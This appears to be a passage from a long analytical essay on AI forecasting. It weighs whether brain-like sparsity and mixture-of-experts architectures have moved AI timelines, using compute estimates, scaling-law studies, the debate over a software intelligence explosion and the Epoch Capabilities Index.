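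### One learning system or many specialists?

Some researchers see the cortex as largely one general learning system whose parts specialise because they receive different signals. The structure of the cortex gives this view some support. Lennie notes that mammals have about 100,000 neurons under each square millimetre of cortex whatever their brain size, except in the primary visual area of primates, which may have twice as many. Mriganka Sur and others rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. This area learned to process images, though less sharply than the normal visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see.

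Another argument, from evolution, is that people are more intelligent than other primates mainly because they have more cortex and a longer childhood in which to train it. Human brains have the same main parts as those of other mammals, and the human lineage had little time to develop a completely new design.

Others emphasise how much of the specialisation is in place at birth. Genes lay down most of the long-range wiring before a child has seen or heard much, which is why the visual cortex is in the same place in different people. The cortex adds few or no neurons after that. Patients who lose part of it to a stroke often recover some function, largely because surviving tissue nearby takes over, but they rarely recover everything. Human evolution also enlarged some regions more than others, especially those that support planning and language.

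Fixed wiring doesn't rule out general learning, because artificial networks also have fixed wiring and learn by changing the strength of their connections. Both views can be partly right, since similar tissue may learn many different things while inherited wiring determines which inputs each area learns from.

Whether specialisation comes mainly from the input or from inherited wiring affects how much design work modular AI systems would need. If it comes mainly from the input, developers can let training divide up the work, as EMO does. If it depends on inherited wiring, they would have to work out a good division themselves or search for one, as evolution did over hundreds of millions of years. The ferret experiments suggest that at least some specialisation needs only a suitable input, but that input reached its target through existing connections.

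### From spikes to FLOP

Brain sparsity enters forecasts of AI through estimates of how much computing the brain does. The usual method is to multiply three numbers:

FLOP per second = synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spike per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. He stresses that the science is far from settled.

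Many earlier estimates, including those of Ralph Merkle (1989), Nick Bostrom (1998) and Ray Kurzweil (1999), assumed average firing rates that Carlsmith considers too high. Max Tegmark (2017), by contrast, used one spike per second. The table leaves out Bostrom's additional factor of five bits per signal.

| Estimate | Synapses | Assumed spikes per second | Signals per second | At one spike per second |
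|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^15 |

Using the same firing rate reduces the gap between the highest and lowest estimates from 50-fold to tenfold and lowers Kurzweil's figure by a factor of 200. If all neurons constantly fired at 100 spikes per second, Carlsmith's range would become 10^16 to 10^19. An Nvidia B200 chip can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, which would be enough for Carlsmith's central figure, but 10^19 would take more than 4,000 of them.

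The firing rate also affects estimates of training compute. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second does 10^24 FLOP in that time. With a firing rate 100 times higher, it would do 10^26. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as in the earlier example, AI would reach the higher figure 3.3 years after the lower one. Matching the brain's total doesn't guarantee human abilities. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the lower figure, and the model still can't do everything a 30-year-old can. Carlsmith warns that having enough hardware is not the same as having the right software, and that training a system takes far more computation than running it once.

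These estimates also assume that a computer can fully exploit the brain's sparsity, because they count a synapse only when a spike reaches it. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second, regardless of spikes, would need 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second even at one operation per update. Counting spikes may also miss useful work that synapses do. Carlsmith cites a 2010 estimate by Rahul Sarpeshkar of at least 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, which includes learning and other processes.

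A low firing rate doesn't reduce the memory needed to store the synapses. If each synapse corresponds to one parameter, the brain has 36 to 360 times as many parameters as Kimi K3. Carlsmith leaves memory out by assuming that only arithmetic limits a computer, which is rarely true for sparse models on real hardware.

### Does a sparse brain mean that sparse AI will scale?

A writer on an online forum argues that sparsity is so common in intelligent systems that it would be strange if AI models didn't benefit from it more as they grew. The writer calls this a strong but vague heuristic and also relies on measured scaling laws. Salatiello makes a broader case for modularity, starting from how efficiently people learn. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times what a 20-watt brain uses in 18 years. A person would need thousands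 of years to read the training text of a current model.

These gaps are real, but they don't show how much modularity contributes to them, because a brain also differs from GPT-3 in its physical components and learning rules, and evolution shaped it before birth. The energy comparison is also between one person and a model that can serve millions of people after a single training run.

A more direct objection is that neurons may fire sparsely because spikes are expensive, and not because sparse codes are better for thinking. A simple model shows how strongly the best level of activity depends on the price. If a share p of neurons is active at any moment, each neuron can carry on average at most

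H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is highest when half the neurons are active. Now suppose that an active neuron uses r times as much energy as a silent one, so the average energy per neuron is 1 + (r − 1) · p. The most economical code has the highest ratio of information to energy.

If active and silent neurons use the same amount of energy, the best share of active neurons is still 50%. It falls to about 16% if an active neuron uses ten times as much energy as a silent one, and to about 3% if it uses 100 times as much. Lennie estimates that a neuron uses more than 100 times as much energy to signal strongly as it does at rest, and cites a published analysis that also gives about 3%. In more detailed models, accounting for energy use also favours lower activity. According to *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, neurons that only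 have to transmit as much information as possible should use all their firing rates equally often, and penalising energy use shifts them towards lower rates.

Ordinary chips rarely benefit from scattered zeros, so a silent unit in a dense model saves little computation. An MoE model is closer to the brain because it skips the arithmetic for idle experts. The objection weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it, because both systems can store much more than they use at any moment. It does mean that the best level of sparsity for AI depends on the relative resources that arithmetic, memory and communication require, so the brain's 1% or 3% can't be used to set it.

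The forum argument is about scaling, so it matters whether larger brains gain more from sparsity. Lennie's comparison of humans and rats is the closest evidence here. A spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, because human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses, but human cortex uses only a third as much glucose per gram. Lennie concludes that far fewer neurons are active in the human brain. The energy needed for each spike is enough to explain this, so the greater sparsity of the larger, more intelligent brain doesn't necessarily support the forum argument. The comparison can't show how well a human brain would think if it had the energy to be more active.

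Experiments with AI models can make that comparison, and they are much better evidence that sparsity saves training compute and that the saving may grow with scale. They also show that the analogy with the brain fails when it comes to learning from limited data. People learn from far less text than language models do, while MoE models do best with even more text than dense ones, so choosing a few experts per token doesn't reproduce whatever lets the brain learn from so little.

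## How far have sparse architectures moved AI timelines, and how far could they still?

Mixtures of experts have probably brought AI progress forward by two months to a year. The low figure applies if they halve the compute needed to reach a given loss, and the high figure if they cut it at least sevenfold. Even sparser models might bring progress forward by a few more months. The compute saving also grows with the size of training runs, but this adds only about three weeks for each year that training compute keeps growing at its recent pace. Most of the software progress of the past decade came from other changes.

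### When leading models became sparse

Google built very large sparse language models early, following GShard with GLaM, a 1.2-trillion-parameter mixture of experts, in December 2021. But these were research systems, and the best-known models with published designs over the next two years, such as Google's PaLM and Meta's first two Llama generations, were dense. The table lists some later models and how outsiders know their architectures.

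| Release | Model | Design | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | Rumours of a mixture of experts |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral AI) | Mixture of experts | Open weights |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Mixture of experts | Google's announcement, without sizes |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Dense | Open weights |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | Mixture of experts | Open weights |
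| April 2025 | Llama 4 (Meta) | Mixture of experts | Open weights |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Mixture of experts | Open weights |

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture from its technical report. From mid-2023, people outside the company claimed the model was a mixture of experts with well over a trillion parameters. Many researchers came to treat this as fact, but OpenAI didn't confirm it.

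Among models with known designs, most of the switch to sparse architectures happened between late 2023 and the spring of 2025. If the rumour that GPT-4 is sparse is true, OpenAI had switched by 2022, when it trained that model. The usual estimates of software progress end in 2023, so they may include the whole effect of sparse models at one laboratory and almost none of it at another.

### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

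Anson Ho and others produced the most widely used of these estimates in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They compared hundreds of models and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. People usually quote the result as threefold progress a year.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the gain. They multiplied the 7.9-fold advantage of their small modern model over the older LSTM by published estimates for mixtures of experts (2-fold), better datasets (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold). Together these explained a factor of 76 and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

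Much of the gap disappears if some of the gains grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. They subtracted 1.9 from the loss, the part they assumed no amount of compute could remove. The remaining loss fell as compute to the power of −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage was 29-fold at the lower of the two loss levels they compared, and their fitted curves imply an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets.

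Another gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI advised developers to put most of it into bigger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow equally fast. Following the old advice wastes little compute in a small training run but a lot in a huge one.

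The table breaks down the gains in the current version for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size that version gives for 2023. Gains multiply, so the shares use logarithms, which count every doubling equally. Gundlach and colleagues report a combined 2.6-fold gain for the last two rows, which the table separates into mixtures of experts and everything else by simple division.

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
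|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of text and model size | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | 9% |
| Other changes since 2017 | 1.3 | 3% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total, and both depend on scale. Mixtures of experts come third, with a fixed gain that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature.

The total is very uncertain. The largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a nearly 100,000-fold increase in compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. In these tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

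Scale dependence also makes the measured speed of software progress depend on the baseline. If a company trains a larger sparse Transformer every year without changing the design, its models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM. They stay exactly twice as efficient as a dense Transformer, assuming the gain from experts is fixed at a factor of two. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would therefore report rapid software progress even though the company had invented nothing new.

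### Twofold or eightfold?

Gundlach and colleagues took their factor of 2 for mixtures of experts from earlier comparisons and didn't train any such models themselves. Those comparisons include a 2021 study of image models that found slightly less than 2 and a 2024 study of language models that found much less. Gundlach and colleagues left out a larger reported gain because the models in that comparison didn't have equal compute.

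The forum writer who appealed to the brain's sparsity thinks this is far too low. Scaling-law studies that use many small experts, as modern models do, find larger multipliers that grow with compute. The writer puts the gain at around eightfold for today's leading models. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the same objection. It cites the sevenfold gain that Tian and colleagues predicted at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP from the work of Krajewski's group. The forum writer suspects the 20-fold figure is too high.

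If the table used a factor of 8 instead of 2, the total would be 13,400, which is within a factor of about 1.6 of the original 22,000. Scale-dependent changes would then account for 97% of the gain instead of 88%.

But that substitution would be an anachronism, because the studies with the large multipliers date from 2024 and later. Gundlach and colleagues say they left out newer ways of scaling the number of experts because their account ends in 2023. A gain of 2 may be about right for the sparse models of 2023, and a gain of 7 or 8 for those of 2026. The higher figure has better support for current designs because Tian and colleagues checked it by training a sparse and a dense model on a trillion tokens.

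*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also classifies mixtures of experts as an advance that depends on compute, with a 7- to 11-fold gain in compute efficiency. The 7 comes from Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same arithmetic per token. The 11 comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, but the difference between those models has several explanations besides sparsity. The paper also mentions a DeepSeek model that matched the dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, which would be a gain of only 2.5.

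Their classification is weaker evidence of a growing multiplier than it seems. It rests partly on big sparse models needing a lot of memory and fast links, which helps explain why large companies use them but doesn't imply that the saving in FLOP rises with scale. Their own experiments didn't include mixture-of-experts models. They did test sparse attention, which had a multiplier of 0.52 in a model with 50 million parameters and 0.96 in one with 110 million. It hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

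Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, is closer to the low estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) starts from the factor of 2 and raises it to about 3 to allow for refinements in DeepSeek-V3. Byrnes thinks that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, though he describes himself as far from an expert on the subject. If mixture-of-experts alone accounts for a factor of 7 or 8, either his total is too low or most other inventions have contributed very little.

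### How fast software improves

Converting a multiplier into time requires knowing how fast effective compute grows. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use. The growth from software is much harder to estimate.

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, counting gains from methods applied after the main training. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times as fast as it was.

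Ho also doubts that new algorithms could explain such speed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so tenfold progress a year would make it about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The newer model has experts and better attention, but otherwise the two designs look rather similar. On a logarithmic scale, a sevenfold gain from experts would be only 14% of a millionfold gain.

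Better data could supply much of the rest, as Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Beren also notes that architectural changes had recently begun to matter more than they did from 2022 to 2024. Part of the argument concerns distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so some apparent software progress comes from uncounted compute.

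Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared how much progress came from model design and how much from data. For model design, they compared GPT-2 with OLMo 2, a dense model from the Allen Institute for AI. For data, they compared OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, with the much larger and better-filtered UltraFineWeb. On what they call a naive reading, better data produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Because OLMo 2 is dense, the comparison leaves out the gain from mixture-of-experts, which may be the largest change to model design in those years.

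Byrnes gives another example from outside the large laboratories. Nanochat, a small dense model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about 600 times less to train than GPT-2 did in 2019. He guesses that the saving is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from faster code and 8-fold from better data. Whatever the true split, none of the saving came from mixture-of-experts layers.

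Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain for Kimi K3, which came out a year after K2. That suggests a pace nearer the lower estimates, but the figure may leave out gains from reinforcement learning, which Ho includes in his tenfold guess.

### From multipliers to months

Without mixtures of experts, developers would have to wait until ordinary growth made up for the lost multiplier. The delay in years is

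ln(multiplier) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and software improves 3-fold, effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year. For a multiplier of 7, the delay is ln 7 / ln 12.3 = 0.78 years, or about nine months. The table repeats this calculation for other assumptions. These delays are simple arithmetic from rounded inputs and do not appear in any of the studies.

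| Compute multiplier | Delay if software improves 3-fold a year | Delay if software improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 7 | 9 months | 6 months |
| 8 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 14.5 | 13 months | 9 months |

The last row uses the multiplier that Tian and colleagues' formula gives for a 10^25 FLOP training run with an activation ratio of 3.1%, an extrapolation far beyond their data. Even this optimistic figure equals only about a year of progress. When effective compute grows 12-fold a year, only a revolutionary change could add much more than that.

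These delays are probably somewhat too short, because the growth rates already include the gains from mixtures of experts. If the sevenfold gain arrived evenly over three years and was part of the threefold yearly software progress, mixtures of experts contributed a factor of 1.9 a year and all other software a factor of 1.6. Without mixtures of experts, effective compute would then have grown 6.4-fold a year instead of 12.3-fold, and catching up would have taken about 12 months instead of nine.

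Other considerations make the delay shorter. By the rough estimate for the Amazon cluster, a sevenfold saving in FLOP is only a 2.2-fold saving in chip time, worth about four months. If mixture-of-experts models hadn't worked, laboratories would also have moved the same engineers to other projects, some of which would have succeeded.

The delays are also calculated at equal loss. If large sparse models reason slightly worse than dense ones at equal loss, as Nakamura and colleagues found with small models, then sparsity speeds up progress in reasoning by fewer months than the delays suggest.

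### What sparsity can still add

So far the multiplier has been a one-time boost. In Tian and colleagues' formula, at an activation ratio of 3.1%, it also grows as roughly the 0.1 power of compute. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.15 (4.1^0.1) each year.

That steepens the trend only slightly. With effective compute growing 12.3-fold a year, a yearly factor of 1.15 equals 0.056 years of progress, or about three weeks. After five years, AI would be three to four months ahead of where it would be with a fixed multiplier. The multiplier would take almost five years to double, because doubling requires a thousandfold increase in compute. For very sparse models, the yearly factor is 1.19, which makes little difference.

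Making the expert layers sparser offers another one-time gain. By the same formula, it could at most double the multiplier of a model as sparse as Kimi K3, which would be worth about three months. Memory and communication limits would stop developers well before they reached that maximum.

DeepSeek's table of phrases, with its multiplier of 1.09, adds less than two weeks of progress by this measure. The calculation misses most of the benefit of sparse attention, which comes on long texts, and it can't measure the effect of the shorter development cycles that modularity might bring.

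A new sparse design could do better than any of these. Someone extrapolating from improvements to LSTMs before 2017 would not have predicted the Transformer.

### Can software accelerate on its own?

Scale-dependent gains matter for whether a software intelligence explosion could shorten AI timelines. If AI systems take over AI research, they could make software more efficient. The same chips could then run more and better AI researchers, which would improve software faster still. This could happen quickly because it wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories or power stations.

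In the usual model, returns measure how much software efficiency improves when cumulative research effort doubles. Returns are 1 if efficiency also doubles and 2 if it quadruples. Progress keeps accelerating if returns are above 1 and gradually slows if they are below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Ho sees two errors in these estimates, with opposite effects. First, they assume that software improves threefold a year. If the true figure is tenfold, the same research effort has achieved more, so the returns are higher. Ho says several times higher, but by his definition they would be about 2.1 times higher (ln 10 / ln 3). Second, the estimates assume that research produced the whole gain. If much of it came from running a few old inventions at ever larger scale, research achieved less than it seemed to, and that part of the gain would stop as soon as training compute stopped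 growing.

Forethought used an earlier version of the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much efficiency gains depend on compute growth. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose training runs grew with the trend, but only 155-fold for those who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled every 7 months with growing compute and every 13 months with fixed compute. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, so progress at fixed compute has been much slower since then.

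Mixtures of experts add little to the argument for a compute bottleneck. If compute stopped growing, the yearly factor of 1.15 would disappear, and software that had been improving threefold a year would improve 2.6-fold. But a laboratory that discovered mixtures of experts after compute stopped growing would still get the full gain for models of its current size. The argument therefore depends mostly on the Transformer and on the assumption that future inventions will resemble it.

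Ho gives several reasons for caution. The evidence for scale dependence comes mainly from a single paper with tiny models. Its extrapolation implied about 2.2-fold progress a year, well below his own guess of 10-fold, so something else must also have contributed. Capabilities also improved in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. If progress comes from data, automated researchers might keep it going without larger training runs by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it.

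Automated researchers might also find designs that need no extra compute. They could discover many small improvements that work at any scale, or an architecture that performs poorly in small models but far surpasses the Transformer at sizes laboratories can already afford. Ho can't rule this out, but thinks such designs must be hard to find because people have been looking for them for years. Someone who expects the explosion would answer that millions of tireless automated researchers are better at searching than a few thousand people.

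Searching for better ideas takes compute too. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. The reverse problem may be worse. An invention that helps only in large models will look useless in small experiments, and researchers with a fixed supply of chips can test only a few ideas at full size. More intelligence could help them guess which ones to test.

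According to Forethought, the same facts could also make an explosion more likely. Each increase in compute may make some inventions worthwhile that did nothing for smaller models. If automation arrives after a large increase, the researchers could find many unexplored ideas that already work on the chips they have. The slow progress at 10^18 FLOP would then be a poor guide to what they could find at 10^27 or 10^32. This is possible, but the record contains only two large scale-dependent inventions, so nobody can estimate how many others remain to be found.

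Ho now thinks a software explosion is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't think the bottleneck is strong enough to rule it out. He puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15%. At 12.3-fold growth a year, a gain that size would normally take four and a half years of larger training runs and better software combined.

### A different design altogether

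Byrnes expects a sudden jump from a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that this kind of algorithm will become superintelligent and that language models never will. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system to human level, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022.

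Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would take at most about two years to go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people, and perhaps no time at all. That step might need 30 person-years of research or less. Language models become useful early because they get much of their ability by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so by the time it did anything impressive, it would already have nearly all the machinery it needed to go further. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little to go beyond it.

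In his 2026 essay, Byrnes connects this to the history of language models. He argues that if researchers have found less than a tenfold gain in learning algorithms since the Transformer, then people who adopt a new approach must get close to its limits quickly. He infers that the next approach would also mature quickly, and with much cheaper experiments, though he calls this weak evidence. It is weaker still if experts alone saved a factor of 7 or 8 and designers took until 2024 to work out how to use them well, because the field would then have been further from its limits in 2018 than he assumes.

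A thousandfold reduction in compute would equal almost three years of progress at the 12.3-fold rate, compared with nine months for mixtures of experts. This comparison understates the advance Byrnes has in mind, because he believes that no amount of compute would give language models the same capabilities.

Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. He proposes using about as much compute as a gaming card provides, roughly 10^14 operations per second. That is within Carlsmith's range for matching the brain, though below Carlsmith's central estimate, and the range is for running such a system, not training it. Critics ask why nobody has found such a powerful method after decades of research. Byrnes answers that some simple ideas are hard to find, which is true but doesn't indicate when anyone will find this one. In 2025 he guessed that it would take 5 to 25 years.

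Sparsity plays little part in his argument, and mixtures of experts lack the brain's ability to learn from little data. Progress in sparse language models therefore does not indicate that a brain-like system is near.

### DeepSeek-V3, Llama and who gains

DeepSeek-V3 is the most famous example of a sparse model trained with little compute. According to figures Sanderson and colleagues cite, its training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Llama 3.1 405B was no better, but took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, 11 times as many.

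The two models' sizes explain nearly all of this difference. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama used all of its 405 billion parameters for each of 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 11.5 times as much. Both companies got about the same amount of useful arithmetic out of each chip-hour. DeepSeek did so partly by using 8-bit numbers, which its chips process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Meta used.

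For DeepSeek-V3's activation ratio and granularity, Tian and colleagues' formula predicts a multiplier of about 12. This is close to the factor of 11 from the comparison, but the comparison doesn't isolate the architecture. V3 also had different training text and a more efficient form of attention, and it was trained to predict more than one token at a time. After the main training, DeepSeek used another of its models to teach V3 to reason. V3 also came out five months later. Over five months, ordinary software progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 at a rate of threefold a year, or 2.6 at tenfold. If all of those gains were real and separate from the gain from experts, experts would account for a factor of 4 to 7 instead of 11.

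The reported training hours also exclude failed experiments and earlier research, and some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures altogether. To measure how much the mixture-of-experts design contributed, DeepSeek would have to train a dense model with the same data and methods as V3. A dense model of V3's size would cost ten times as much to train.

Sparsity may favour large or small developers, depending on what limits them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that companies with large budgets gain most from scale-dependent inventions. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law, the regular improvement of chips, would bring. The difference is smaller for mixtures of experts. By the formula of Tian and colleagues, they reduce the compute needed by a factor about three times as large for a developer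 with 10^25 FLOP as for one with 10^20, though both save a lot.

DeepSeek's example supports the opposite view. Despite restricted access to chips, the company trained a model that competed with Meta's, then published the design for anyone to copy. A sparse design gives every developer more capability per FLOP, including those a government is trying to hold back. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips can slow a country's AI development but can't stop it.

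The same uncertainty affects proposals to cap the size of training runs. One proposal would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research, because it assumes that software progress would otherwise let developers do three times as much under the cap each year. Forethought points out that if most gains depend on growing compute, progress under a fixed cap would be slower than that, and restricting research would be less necessary. Mixtures of experts fit this argument only partly, because switching from a dense to a sparse model under that cap would give a developer the equivalent of roughly 10^25 FLOP at once, by the extrapolated formula, and little more in later years. Since most developers of large models have already switched, a cap set today would have to account for that gain from the start.

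## Which measurements would tell an acceleration from a bottleneck?

The most useful experiment would compare separately tuned dense and sparse models at several training budgets, measuring the compute multiplier and the time each model takes on the same chips. For roughly $1.4 million, it could probably show whether the gain is fixed or grows with compute, up to about 10^22 FLOP. Public measures of capability show that AI progress sped up in 2024, but they can't make this distinction because reasoning training, data, distillation and spending were changing in the same years as architectures.

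### Six measures and three hypotheses

Sparsity could give AI progress a single jump, raise its rate for as long as training runs keep growing, or help only until something else runs short. The table lists what we would expect to see in each case.

| Measure | Single jump | Lasting rise in rate | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier as compute grows | Same at every budget | Keeps growing | Grows, then levels off or falls |
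| Gain from each further halving of the activation ratio | Shrinks towards nothing | Holds up, or recovers at larger budgets | Remains in FLOP but disappears in chip time |
| Loss per hour on a fixed cluster | Sparse models keep a steady lead | The lead widens with each larger cluster | The lead narrows, and the best models stop getting sparser |
| Reasoning at equal loss | Sparse and dense models are equal | Equal, including in large models | Sparse models fall behind, more so when very sparse |
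| Cost per completed task | Drops once, then follows the old trend | Falls faster than before, year after year | Falls faster at first, then flattens |
| Capability per year | Rises quickly for a while, then at the old pace | Stays above the old pace | Rises quickly, then at the old pace or slower |

If a lasting rise came from yearly jumps, each design would have a fixed multiplier, and researchers would have to compare successive designs with the same dense model to see the trend.

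The second measure is easy to test because the predictions with and without a limit on the gain differ so much. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, at 10^22 FLOP and a granularity of 12, halving the activation ratio from 12.5% to 6.25% makes the multiplier 1.46 times as large. The next three halvings give factors of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.20, and going from 0.8% to 0.4% gives only 1.12. Without the correction that limits the gain, every halving would give 1.57. Training two models at the sparse end of that range would provide strong evidence on whether the limit is real.

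Cost per completed task is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. A model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $2 per completed task, while one that costs $1.20 and succeeds 80% of the time costs $1.50. This measure reflects memory, communication and the length of the model's reasoning, which training FLOP don't include. But published prices also include profit margins and discounts, so timing open models on the same hardware is better.

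### The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's horizons

Individual benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, soon become too easy to measure long-run progress. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and for each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve of the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k · (A − D)))

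where A is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply scores rise with capability. If D is 150 and k is 0.2, a model at 145 should score 27% and one at 155 should score 73%. The fit uses no information about release dates or compute, so it doesn't assume a trend over time.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Epoch found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons from October 2024.

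The faster pace continued into the autumn of 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score in September, at 166. GPT-5 had scored 150 thirteen months earlier, so the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. That is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found since September 2024, and shows no sign of a second break in the trend.

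The switch to sparse models might explain up to half of the acceleration. Suppose the index rose 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Over the next 20 months, the faster pace would add about 12 points more than the old pace would have. A sevenfold compute multiplier equals about nine months of progress, or 6 points at the old pace. Sparsity would account for half of the acceleration only if every leading laboratory got the full gain in those 20 months and none had any of it before. If the rumours about GPT-4 are true, OpenAI had part of the gain by 2022.

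Until those 20 months are over, a one-time gain of 12 points also looks the same on the index as a permanent change of slope. Epoch AI notes that its test for accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

Other problems come from the scale itself. On the S-shaped curve, a perfect score would imply infinite capability, so Epoch has to cap such scores below 100%. In the example above, a cap of 99.9% instead of 99% would raise the capability implied by that one benchmark by nearly 12 points. Other benchmarks would dilute the effect, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice of cap does matter for the current version of the index. That version uses a new statistical model, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced to estimate uncertainty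 better. Scores can also differ between Epoch's tables. Llama 3 70B has 119.1 points in one and 122.6 in another, a difference equal to three months of recent progress.

A single number also hides uneven progress. Lee gives Astra 170 points for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Time horizons are easier to interpret but hard to measure once models can do nearly all the tasks in the set.

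### What else changed in those years

Reasoning training is the most obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and Epoch AI found that the best score among models without such training rose by only 6 points a year. According to Epoch's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg concluded in 2025 that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer.

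Some open models show the effect with the architecture held constant. The two models in each row of the table have the same experts and activation ratio.

| Model without reasoning training | Score | Reasoning version | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 5.5 |
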